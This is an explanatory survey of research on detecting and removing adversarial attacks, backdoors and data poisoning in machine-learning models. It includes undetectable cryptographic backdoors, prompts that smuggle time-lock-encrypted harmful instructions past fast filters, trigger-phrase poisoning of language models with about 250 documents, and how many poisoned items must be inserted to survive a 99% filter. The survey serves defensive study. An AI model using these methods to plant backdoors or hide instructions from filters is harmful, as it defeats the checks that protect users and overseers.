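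These figures are implausible mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. Some designers may not have meant to make a worst-case claim. But the bound also counts some images twice, such as a clean image that the detector flags and the classifier gets wrong, so the implied accuracy could be higher than the table shows.

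A detector can pass the test and still not work. The noise-stability detector of Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed, even though the strongest attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The same calculation works for newer detectors. In *Learning to Verify*, a second network checks the classifier's answers. Averaged over three training runs on CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean error was 7.0%, the detector flagged 5.6% of clean images, and 57.2% of successful attacks at 8/255 went undetected. The implied robust accuracy is therefore at least 30%, which is believable but unimpressive. A classifier that never rejects anything also counts as a detector, and the best one on the leaderboard has about 75% robust accuracy at 8/255, with similar accuracy on clean images. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since that classifier is much larger. With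 an ℓ2 budget of 3, however, 95.6% of successful attacks on the new detector's classifier went undetected, and the calculation then gives no useful lower bound on robust accuracy.

Tramèr's definition may also be too lenient on detectors, because it doesn't penalize them for rejecting a slightly altered image. In practice, the alteration could be harmless, such as mild compression, and a legitimate user would get no answer. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty for rejection that depends on how much the image has changed. A defender can set the penalty high for tiny changes, which the classifier ought to handle, and low for large ones.

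### Does computing power help?

A skeptic could accept the theorem and still believe the results claimed for the 12 detectors. If those results hold, the theorem implies only that a very slow robust classifier exists, and slow classifiers may be far more robust than fast ones.

Tramèr concedes that nobody knows, but gives reasons to doubt it. Both constructions use the detector or classifier as it is, so they need no additional training data, and data seem to be scarcer than computing power. For one synthetic task with Gaussian classes, theorists proved that a more robust classifier needs more examples, no matter how much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already achieves 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new ones. The slow classifier also does its extra computing only at inference, which is presumably less useful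 than unlimited computing during training.

Theorists have constructed unnatural tasks in which limited computing power is the obstacle to robustness, and for those tasks the theorem implies little about efficient detectors. Limits caused by a shortage of data, however, also apply to detectors. If no classifier can be robust at distance ε with a given amount of data, no detector can be robust at 2ε with that amount.

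Results for certified defenses closely match the factor of two. One classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and an efficient detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr gives this agreement limited weight because unlimited computing power would clearly help with certification by letting a defender check every image within the budget.

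Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare the worst-case difficulty of the attacker's and defender's problems. They study networks built from ReLU units, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker must decide whether some small change to the input alters the network's answer. This problem is NP-complete, so a proposed change is easy to check but finding one can be very hard. A defender training a network must decide whether there are weights for which no small change alters the answer. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, even when the network only has to be robust on a single image. Complexity theorists generally believe that such problems would remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly.

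The advantage shifts to the defender if the check happens at inference time. The paper's method, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on each incoming image to check whether any image within ε gets a different label. It is close to Tramèr's second construction, but searches the full distance. If an attacker changed the label by moving an image at most ε, the original image is within range, so an exact search always detects the attack. An attacker who makes a larger change has to find a wrongly labelled image whose whole neighbourhood has the same wrong label. The attacker's problem is now $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, while the defender's search is NP-hard.

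An exact search isn't always necessary. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, a pool of seven ordinary attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labelled image by only 2% to 5% on average. But a detector of this kind also flags clean images near a decision boundary. With an ordinary classifier and a budget of 8/255, nearly every image is near a boundary, so the defender would still need a robust classifier.

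These are worst-case results, and the proofs use networks that compute logical formulas. The results give a plausible reason why attackers keep winning, but they don't show that a typical image classifier is hard to make robust.

### Filtering backdoors and learning despite them

Filtering poisoned examples and learning a backdoor-free model are also nearly the same problem, at least under strong assumptions. Manoj and Blum consider a task with two classes and a family of models that includes a perfect one. The attacker's trigger doesn't change an image's true class, and every poisoned example has the wrong label. The learner picks a model that makes the fewest mistakes on the combined training set.

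Whether a backdoor is possible depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the family of models can label in any combination while still labelling clean data correctly. One such set could be all the stop signs with a yellow square. An attacker can plant a backdoor if the family can memorize at least one set that the attacker's triggers can produce, and $k$ backdoors at once if it can memorize $k$ such sets. If it can memorize none, no backdoor attack of this kind can succeed.

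Linear classifiers have spare capacity when clean data leave many directions unused. If each image has $d$ numbers but clean images vary in only $s$ directions, the memorization capacity is at least $d - s$. The weights in the other directions don't affect the classifier's output on clean images, so training can set them to fit the poisoned data. For 32 × 32 colour pictures enlarged to 224 × 224, the capacity is at least 150,528 − 3,072 = 147,456.

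The attacker doesn't even need to know which directions are unused. On average, a random direction has a fraction $s/d$ of its squared length in the directions that clean images use, which is only 2% for the enlarged pictures. For a random trigger to work with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$d \ge C \, \frac{s \log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance from the clean data to the boundary between the classes. With a wide margin, the small part of the trigger that overlaps with clean directions can't push an image across the true boundary.

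In other cases the capacity is zero. If clean data fill a convex region and the boundary must pass through the origin, tilting the boundary to fit a backdoor will always mislabel some clean data.

The attacker's guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of how many clean ones there are. The number it requires can be far more than an attack needs. For a linear classifier on ImageNet crops and a trigger that works 90% of the time, the formula gives about 1.5 million poisoned examples, ignoring constants. The single-pixel backdoor that Hayase and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10 worked most of the time with 125.

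Manoj and Blum then compare two tasks for the defender. Filtering means deleting enough poison that robust training on the remaining data produces a model that resists every trigger the attacker could use. Robust learning means producing such a model by any method.

If poison makes up at most a third of the training set and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples, the defender can get a robust learner by training on what the filter keeps. More surprisingly, a robust learner can also provide a filter. A robust model gives an image with a trigger its true label, while the poisoned training example has the wrong one, so the disagreement can reveal the poison. The proof of this second result covers training sets with up to one-sixth poison and needs a learner that could tolerate twice the actual amount. This factor of two, which Manoj and Blum attribute to their analysis, is why the equivalence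 is only approximate.

Under these assumptions, a training method that resists backdoors without deleting any examples still gives the defender enough information to find most of the harmful ones, though finding them may take a lot of computation. Detecting the attack and withstanding it are computationally equivalent only if robust training is efficient, as it is for linear classifiers with some simple sets of triggers.

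A yes-or-no warning is easier to get. If the defender has enough data and can find the model with the lowest robust loss, robust training either produces a model that resists the triggers or ends with a high loss, which shows that something is wrong. In a small test on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned images.

For real images, the most restrictive assumption is that the defender knows the set of possible triggers. A defender who prepares for small stickers gets no guarantee against a rotated object. The equivalence also assumes that the poison is mislabeled, so it doesn't cover clean-label attacks.

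### Defense by detection and defense by mitigation

Tramèr's theorem ignores running time and limits the size of the attacker's change. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, April 2025) instead allows the attacker to send any input, but limits everyone's computing time and the number of labelled examples they can draw.

The contest has three rounds. The defender trains a model $f$ and gives it to the attacker, but keeps some information private. The attacker studies $f$ and sends back a batch of inputs. In a defense by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch, and must flag it whenever $f$ gets too much of it wrong. In a defense by mitigation, the defender also produces new answers, and succeeds if they are mostly right or if it flags the batch. Both kinds of defense must flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

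Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for classification, a defense by detection exists exactly when a defense by mitigation does. Converting detection into mitigation is easy, because the defender can return the answers of $f$ together with the detector's flag. To convert mitigation into detection, the defender runs the mitigation procedure in private and flags the batch if the procedure's answers differ too much from those of $f$.

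Suppose the tolerated error rate is 1%. On an ordinary batch, except with small probability, $f$ and the mitigation procedure each get at most 2% of the inputs wrong, so they disagree on at most 4%. The detector can use 4% as its threshold. If an attack makes $f$ wrong on more than 7% of a batch while the mitigation procedure is wrong on at most 3%, they must disagree on more than 4%, and the detector flags the batch. The conversion loosens the error rates but, unlike Tramèr's, adds little running time.

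This argument depends on each input having only one correct label, so that when two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. But two good image generators asked for a picture of a harbour will produce different pictures even when neither has failed, so a detector based on disagreement would flag nearly everything.

Image classification mostly satisfies the condition, so the equivalence applies to it directly. The condition fits less well when a photograph shows both a dog and a tennis ball and either label would be reasonable. The equivalence also doesn't imply that either kind of defense exists for photographs.

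Gluch and Goldwasser built a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection isn't. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level $k$ is itself an input at level $k + \sqrt{k}$ or higher. A model trained on $K$ examples can answer only up to about level $K$, because higher levels require a proof of having seen more examples.

An attacker can start at level 1 and keep feeding the model's answers back to it until it fails. If $K$ is a million, this takes about 2,000 steps. The attacker then encrypts the input the model failed on. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too, so no efficient detector can tell that this one is unusually hard. But a defender who draws roughly $\sqrt{K}$ extra examples, about a thousand here, can answer it.

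The defender could collect those extra examples during training instead, as long as they stay out of the model that the attacker gets to study.

The task relies on unforgeable digital signatures, short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true, and encryption that allows computation on hidden data. It shows that the classification result can't extend to every generative task. Nothing in ordinary image generation resembles the task's levels, so we can't infer from it whether mitigation is easier than detection there.

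### Attacks that work on every model

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss published the October 2026 version as *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. It uses a different framework, which measures each party's computation by its number of logic gates and defines three things.

In a transferable attack, the attacker produces inputs without seeing any particular model. Every defender up to a certain size gets many of these inputs wrong, and none can flag them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. In an adversarial defense, the defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs before the attacker acts. Against each attacker up to a certain size, either the model gets most of the attacker's inputs right or the rule flags them at a different rate from ordinary inputs. In an active adversarial defense, the defender can also do new computation on an input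 before answering it.

This requirement for detection is weaker than the 2025 version, in which the defender had to flag an attack that fooled the model and leave ordinary inputs alone. Now the defender only has to flag attacks and ordinary inputs at different rates on average, and may flag many ordinary inputs.

The main result for classification is that every two-class task a small enough computation can learn has either a transferable attack or an adversarial defense, if the successful side may use about the square of the other side's resources. For example, if the successful side had $10^{12}$ gates, the other would have about a million, reduced by a logarithmic factor. The theorem guarantees this for only half of all input sizes.

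The proof treats the contest as a game in which one player chooses an attacking circuit and the other a defending circuit, each with about $\sqrt{S}$ gates. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a best way of choosing circuits at random, and the value of the game determines which side succeeds. A random choice among roughly $\sqrt{S}$ circuits is nearly as good as the best strategy. Combining them all into one circuit takes about $\sqrt{S} \times \sqrt{S} = S$ gates, which explains the quadratic gap.

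This theorem doesn't depend on an artificial task, so it applies to tasks such as telling photographs of cats from dogs. But it doesn't establish whether the attacker or the defender wins such a task, and it lets the attacker send any input, not only a slightly altered photograph. The guarantees are also weak. With an error parameter of 1%, the attack makes defenders wrong at least 10% of the time. The defense either keeps errors below 25% or flags attacks at a rate that may differ from the ordinary rate by only 0.005 percentage points.

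The paper also gives examples of both outcomes. In its example of a transferable attack, each input contains a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the encrypted bit is the correct label. In ordinary inputs the two bits always match, so a model can get perfect accuracy by reading the visible bit. An attacker chooses the two bits independently, so they differ half the time, and nobody without the secret key can tell when.

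A similar trick creates a transferable attack for a modified version of any two-class task, including one with images. The modified task attaches an encrypted bit to each image and reverses the label if the bit is 1, though the bit is never 1 in ordinary data. The result is mathematically valid but doesn't apply to unmodified photographs, whose labels don't depend on a hidden bit.

The example of a defense is simpler: the inputs are whole numbers, and the label is 1 for every number at or above an unknown threshold and 0 for every number below it. The defender flags any input between the largest number known to be labeled 0 and the smallest known to be labeled 1, because the training examples are consistent with either label there. This works even against attackers with unlimited computing power, because the model can be wrong only in that gap. This would be hard with photographs, because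 a neural network can usually fit either label for a new image.

For generative tasks, active defenses can succeed where ordinary ones fail. In one constructed task, the inputs are snapshots of a long computation that can't be sped up by working in parallel, and a correct answer continues the computation for a certain number of steps. A model published in advance can't cover every snapshot an attacker could produce, but an active defender only has to continue from the one it receives. This task also has no transferable attack at the quadratic gap, so the dichotomy fails for generation.

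For classification, active defenses offer no such advantage. If a defender could answer an attack correctly after seeing it, they could compare that answer with the published model's and flag any disagreement. An ordinary defense would therefore exist too. It is still unknown whether the gap between the two sides has to be quadratic for classification.

### Prompts that no fast filter can separate

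Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models can't be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The filter reads each prompt before the model does, and must block prompts that would lead to harmful answers while letting harmless ones through. It has no access to the model's internal workings.

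The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve but only after a long series of steps. A standard version asks for

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row. Whoever made the puzzle can first reduce the exponent, using $(p-1)(q-1)$, and get the answer in a few thousand steps even if $t$ is a trillion.

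The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted text and the puzzle together look like random bits. A program that writes harmless prompts uses random bits to choose its words, so the attacker supplies these bits instead, and the resulting prompt looks like any other. A specially built language model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell that the instruction is there.

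If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a filter will fail even if it has more computing power than the model, as long as it can't break the encryption. Filters that check the model's answers can fail too, though in that proof the answers are harmful only because they contain hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues also show that rewriting prompts may not help, assuming a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive any rewriting the filter is allowed to do.

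Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that once seemed theoretical, but which thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a fast filter will make any untrusted model safe, though it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people actually use.

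A similar construction should be possible for images, since photographs contain a lot of randomness. The lowest bits of an ImageNet crop alone could hold a hidden message of about 19 kilobytes. But someone would have to build a classifier that looked for the message, and the filter would have to be much weaker than the classifier. *Learning to Verify* uses a second network as large as its classifier, so the second network might also be able to solve a puzzle that the classifier had time to solve.

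## Can harm be removed without detecting anything?

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor that no efficient test could find. Proofs of this cover tasks with a simple mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that classifying photographs is one of them. For images, a defender can instead train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Voting comes with a guarantee that holds even when nobody has detected the poison, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantee covers only a few poisoned images, and voting reduces accuracy a lot.

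### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. A dishonest company returns a classifier with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input to flip the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

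Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats part of each input, such as the lowest bits of the pixels, as a possible signature of the rest. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. A customer who only submits inputs won't find the backdoor, because triggering it requires forging a signature. Reading the code might reveal the checker, but the customer still couldn't produce a trigger.

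The second construction stays hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of random features:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The vectors $g_i$ are random, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The company draws the $g_i$ so that, for a secret vector $s$, every $g_i \cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. The company only needs to supply the random numbers, so this works even if the customer chooses the algorithm and the data and verifies that the company used them.

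Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, so a spectral filter that could find the secret direction would also solve those problems. Further training may not help either, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent can't change.

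*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second construction covers only single-layer networks and that the 2022 paper didn't test it on any real architecture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the key gives its holder no real advantage, because an efficient attacker without the key can do better.

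Their own construction does give the key holder an advantage, in a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input from $n$ numbers to $m$. Adding the secret vector to any input barely changes the network's output, so the network treats two quite different images as nearly the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair. Even with unlimited computing power, a test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one with an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a CIFAR-10 image compressed to 30 numbers, that is about 10%. However, most image classifiers don't have a fixed random first layer.

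### Why controlling the data is not enough

These attackers control the training process or its random numbers, which is more than a data poisoner controls. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought that poisoning alone would probably be detectable, and cited spectral filters as evidence. That evidence is weaker now that Qi and colleagues have designed poison that evades those filters.

Kaneko (2026) gives a better argument in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker teaches a network a trigger rule using only labelled examples, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. So if the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, efficient training can't teach it to the network either.

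Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was simple, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender has correctly marked examples with and without the trigger, which a victim may not have before an attack. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker optimized using the secret rule, so many clean-label attacks may fall outside it.

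### Correcting a program without finding its errors

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose removing backdoors without looking for them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The analogy comes from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper.

Their example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$ more reliably, the user picks a random number $u$ and calls the program three times:

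$$C(x, y) = P\big(P(x, +, u),\; +,\; P(y, -, u)\big)$$

For example, suppose we want to add 37 and 45 modulo 100, with $u = 81$. The first call gives 18 and the second gives 64. The third call adds them to get 82, which is correct.

Each call is right 85% of the time, so all three are right with probability $0.85^3 \approx 61\%$. That is lower than the program's average accuracy, but it applies to every sum, including one that $P$ always gets wrong when given it directly. The user can therefore repeat the calculation with new values of $u$ and take the most common answer, without finding out which sums $P$ gets wrong. After 101 repetitions, the chance that wrong answers form a majority is about 1%, and after 301 it is about 1 in 40,000.

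A task is called random self-reducible if the answer for any particular input can be computed from answers for random inputs. This example works only if the errors are random too. An attacker could make $P$ wrong on every sum that starts with one particular $x$. These sums are a tiny share of all inputs when $n$ is large, but the first call would always fail for that $x$. The method can withstand an attacker only if each query is distributed like an ordinary input, whatever input the attacker has chosen.

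### Tasks where removal provably works

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove a backdoor's harm without detecting it for three kinds of task. In the simplest, the correct label is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers, and inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To get a clean answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, runs the model on both, and uses the straight line through the two resulting labels to estimate the label at $x^*$. The sampling rule ensures that each point, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the whole region, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect either point. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates.

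The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$. Learning a linear function from scratch would take at least on the order of $n$ labelled examples. But extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, the model must be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on nearly all inputs. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, this tolerance is $\delta/61{,}440$. A second version uses some labelled data to reduce the magnification from the order of $n$ to the order of $n^{9/10}$, provided that any noise in the true labels is harmless.

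If the labels follow a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender needs $d+1$ points on the line, and the magnification is on the order of $(nd^2)^d$. For a polynomial of degree 2 and inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, that is about 150 million.

The third result applies to inputs of $n$ values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values, such as $x_1x_4x_7$. The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least $\tau$ in absolute value, as in shallow decision trees. The defender queries the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the parities with large weights. If the model is accurate enough, the list is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then discards the model and builds a complete new one by estimating the weights of the listed parities from clean labelled data.

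However, the suspect model must be very accurate. For decision trees of depth 10 with 1,024 input values, the theorem applies only if the model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. Removal then takes polynomial time, whereas researchers have conjectured that no polynomial-time method can learn functions of this kind from random examples alone.

All three methods work no matter how the attacker built the model, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check. But they depend on assumptions about the true labels. If the labels had no pattern, knowing the correct label for every other input would not help the defender find the label for $x^*$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that in such a case removal takes no less work than learning from scratch.

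None of these results gives a guarantee for image classifiers. Photographs aren't spread evenly over the space of possible pixel values, and nobody has shown that their labels are close to a linear, low-degree polynomial or Fourier-heavy function of the pixels. A defender would need to work out one photograph's label from a model's answers on random others, and there is no obvious equivalent of splitting a sum. Whether real-world data have a suitable structure is an open question. Randomized smoothing works on images, but all its queries are close to the suspect image, where a malicious trainer can corrupt every answer.

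Removal without detection is compatible with Gluch and Goldwasser's result that, for classification, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is, because the two results concern different kinds of detection. Gluch and Goldwasser's defender examines inputs that the attacker has sent, whereas the backdoors of 2022 are undetectable when the defender has only the model and no triggered input to examine.

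### Defending against a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the case where the defender does have an input to examine. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
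4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger $x^*$ is random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell them apart.

If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender takes a small random sample labelled by the suspect function, uses it to predict the label of the given input, and repeats this with new samples. The defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's answer.

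Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. With samples of about 10,000, predictions on ordinary inputs are wrong at most 1% of the time, and each sample has at most a 1% chance of including an input that the backdoor changed. A much larger sample would probably include some of those inputs, and a much smaller one would give worse predictions.

But learning from samples can take too long. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient defense works for every network, although ordinary trained networks may be easier to defend. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defense takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

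In this game the attacker chooses the distribution and the function but not the trigger, whereas in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* the attacker may choose the input but not the distribution or the true labels. An attacker who picks a sticker and then trains a network to respond to it has chosen the trigger, so this game's guarantee doesn't apply directly.

### Outvoting the poison

A defender who controls the training but doesn't trust the data can get a guarantee on real images. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into $k$ parts, train a separate network on each, and combine the networks' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based only on the image itself, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing one image therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote.

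Suppose 250 networks classify a picture, and 150 vote for "dog", 80 for "fish" and 20 for other classes. Each poisoned part can at worst move one vote from "dog" to "fish", which reduces the lead of 70 by two. After 35 such moves the vote is tied at 115 each. In general, if $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or removed images is at most

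$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose. The "dog" answer is thus certified against 35 changes, or 34 if ties go to "fish". Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes one image and adds another, possibly in a different part. So a certificate of 35 covers 35 added images or 17 altered ones.

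The certificate holds for any kind of poison and any label the attacker chooses. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained without poisoned data. As with randomized smoothing, a certified answer can still be wrong.

More parts allow a larger certificate, up to $k/2$, but leave less data for each network. The last column of the table shows how many training images can be added or removed with half of all test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

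| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

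On MNIST, the vote tolerates changes equal to almost 1% of the training set and is still about 93% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate covers nine changes in 50,000 images, and accuracy without any attack is 70%, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. Nine is far fewer than the 125 poisoned images Hayase and colleagues used for their single-pixel backdoor. The vote might still withstand an attack that large, since the certificate assumes that one poisoned image gives the attacker full control of a network.

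### Better certificates, with stronger assumptions

The results improve greatly if the attacker can change only labels. All the networks can then share features learned from all the images without using their labels, so each network needs much less labelled data. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half the test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% clean accuracy. Sharing features this way doesn't help against clean-label poison, which changes the images instead.

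*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the voting method by using each image to train several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, the voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defense when they use the most data-efficient learner, so further large gains would have to come from learners that need less data rather than from better voting.

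*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) starts from a large pretrained model that links images with text, which the defender adapts to a new task with only a few labelled images. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark for learning from few examples, the paper's method certified correct predictions for 96% of test images with three poisoned examples, compared with about 60% for partition-and-vote. The certificate covers only the images used for adaptation, so the defender still has to trust the pretrained model.

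Using more partitions also doesn't always strengthen the guarantee. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues dropped the assumption that a single changed label can flip a network's vote. They instead calculated how many changes each network could withstand, using a mathematical description of extremely wide networks. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the prediction for the median image was certified against 219 changed labels with 10 networks, but only 173 with 1,000 networks. Both figures are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported with a different kind of classifier.

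In several of their tests, a single network trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the corresponding vote. On CIFAR-10, it still had some certified accuracy with 1,000 labels changed (2% of the training set), whereas Levine and Feizi could certify nothing beyond 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and covers only changed labels. For poison that can also alter, add or remove images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still regard partition-and-vote methods as the state of the art.

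## If poison is found, can its effect be undone?

Retraining a model without the poison undoes the damage, but only if the defender has found nearly all the poisoned data, because a few hundred missed items are often enough to bring the attack back. Repairs that take less compute than retraining can remove a simple trigger even when the defender has found only some of the poisoned images, but they have mostly failed against subtler poison.

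### How many poisoned items are enough?

Papers on filters usually report the percentage of poison caught, but an attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned items left. The best evidence for this comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments that models read). The attack worked if the model learned to write gibberish after the trigger.

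The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and adding clean data made little difference.

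Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Attacks on image models can need even fewer items. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that learn to match pictures with captions from a dataset of 3 million pairs. To get one chosen picture misclassified, they added copies of it with captions describing something else, such as a basketball. Three copies were enough 40% of the time. To plant a backdoor, they put a small patch on 300 different pictures, and the attack worked 50% of the time.

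But the number of copies needed varied between the two datasets. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 copies worked only 20% of the time. If only the count mattered, 15 copies should have done at least as well as three. The datasets differ in more than size, so this is weak evidence, but it's a reason not to assume that the language-model result applies exactly to images.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how much worse a model gets on clean text as the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ grows. They prove that if training responds smoothly to poison, the damage is generally proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. A filter that removed 99% of the poison would then reduce the damage by a factor of 10,000. In their training runs, however, the damage followed $C\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number.

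They reproduce this behaviour in a linear model whose data include rare, very large values, which the learner cuts off at a threshold. The probability of a value above $t$ is $t^{-q}$. With the best threshold, $a$ is $q/(q+2)$ when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of samples, and $2-2/q$ when there are far more samples than dimensions. If $q = 3$, the 99% filter reduces the damage by a factor of about 16 in the first case and 460 in the second, so filtering may help much less in high dimensions. However, the theory concerns average quality, and a backdoor can work well without noticeably lowering it.

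### What a 99% filter achieves

If an attack needs $k$ surviving items and a filter catches each item with probability $p$, the attacker has to insert about

$$N = \frac{k}{1-p}$$

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who inserts 25,000 would have 250 survive on average, give or take 16. To be 97.5% sure that at least 250 survive, the attacker would need to insert about 28,300.

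The table applies the same formula to other attacks. The counts come from experiments with different success rates, so they are only rough guides.

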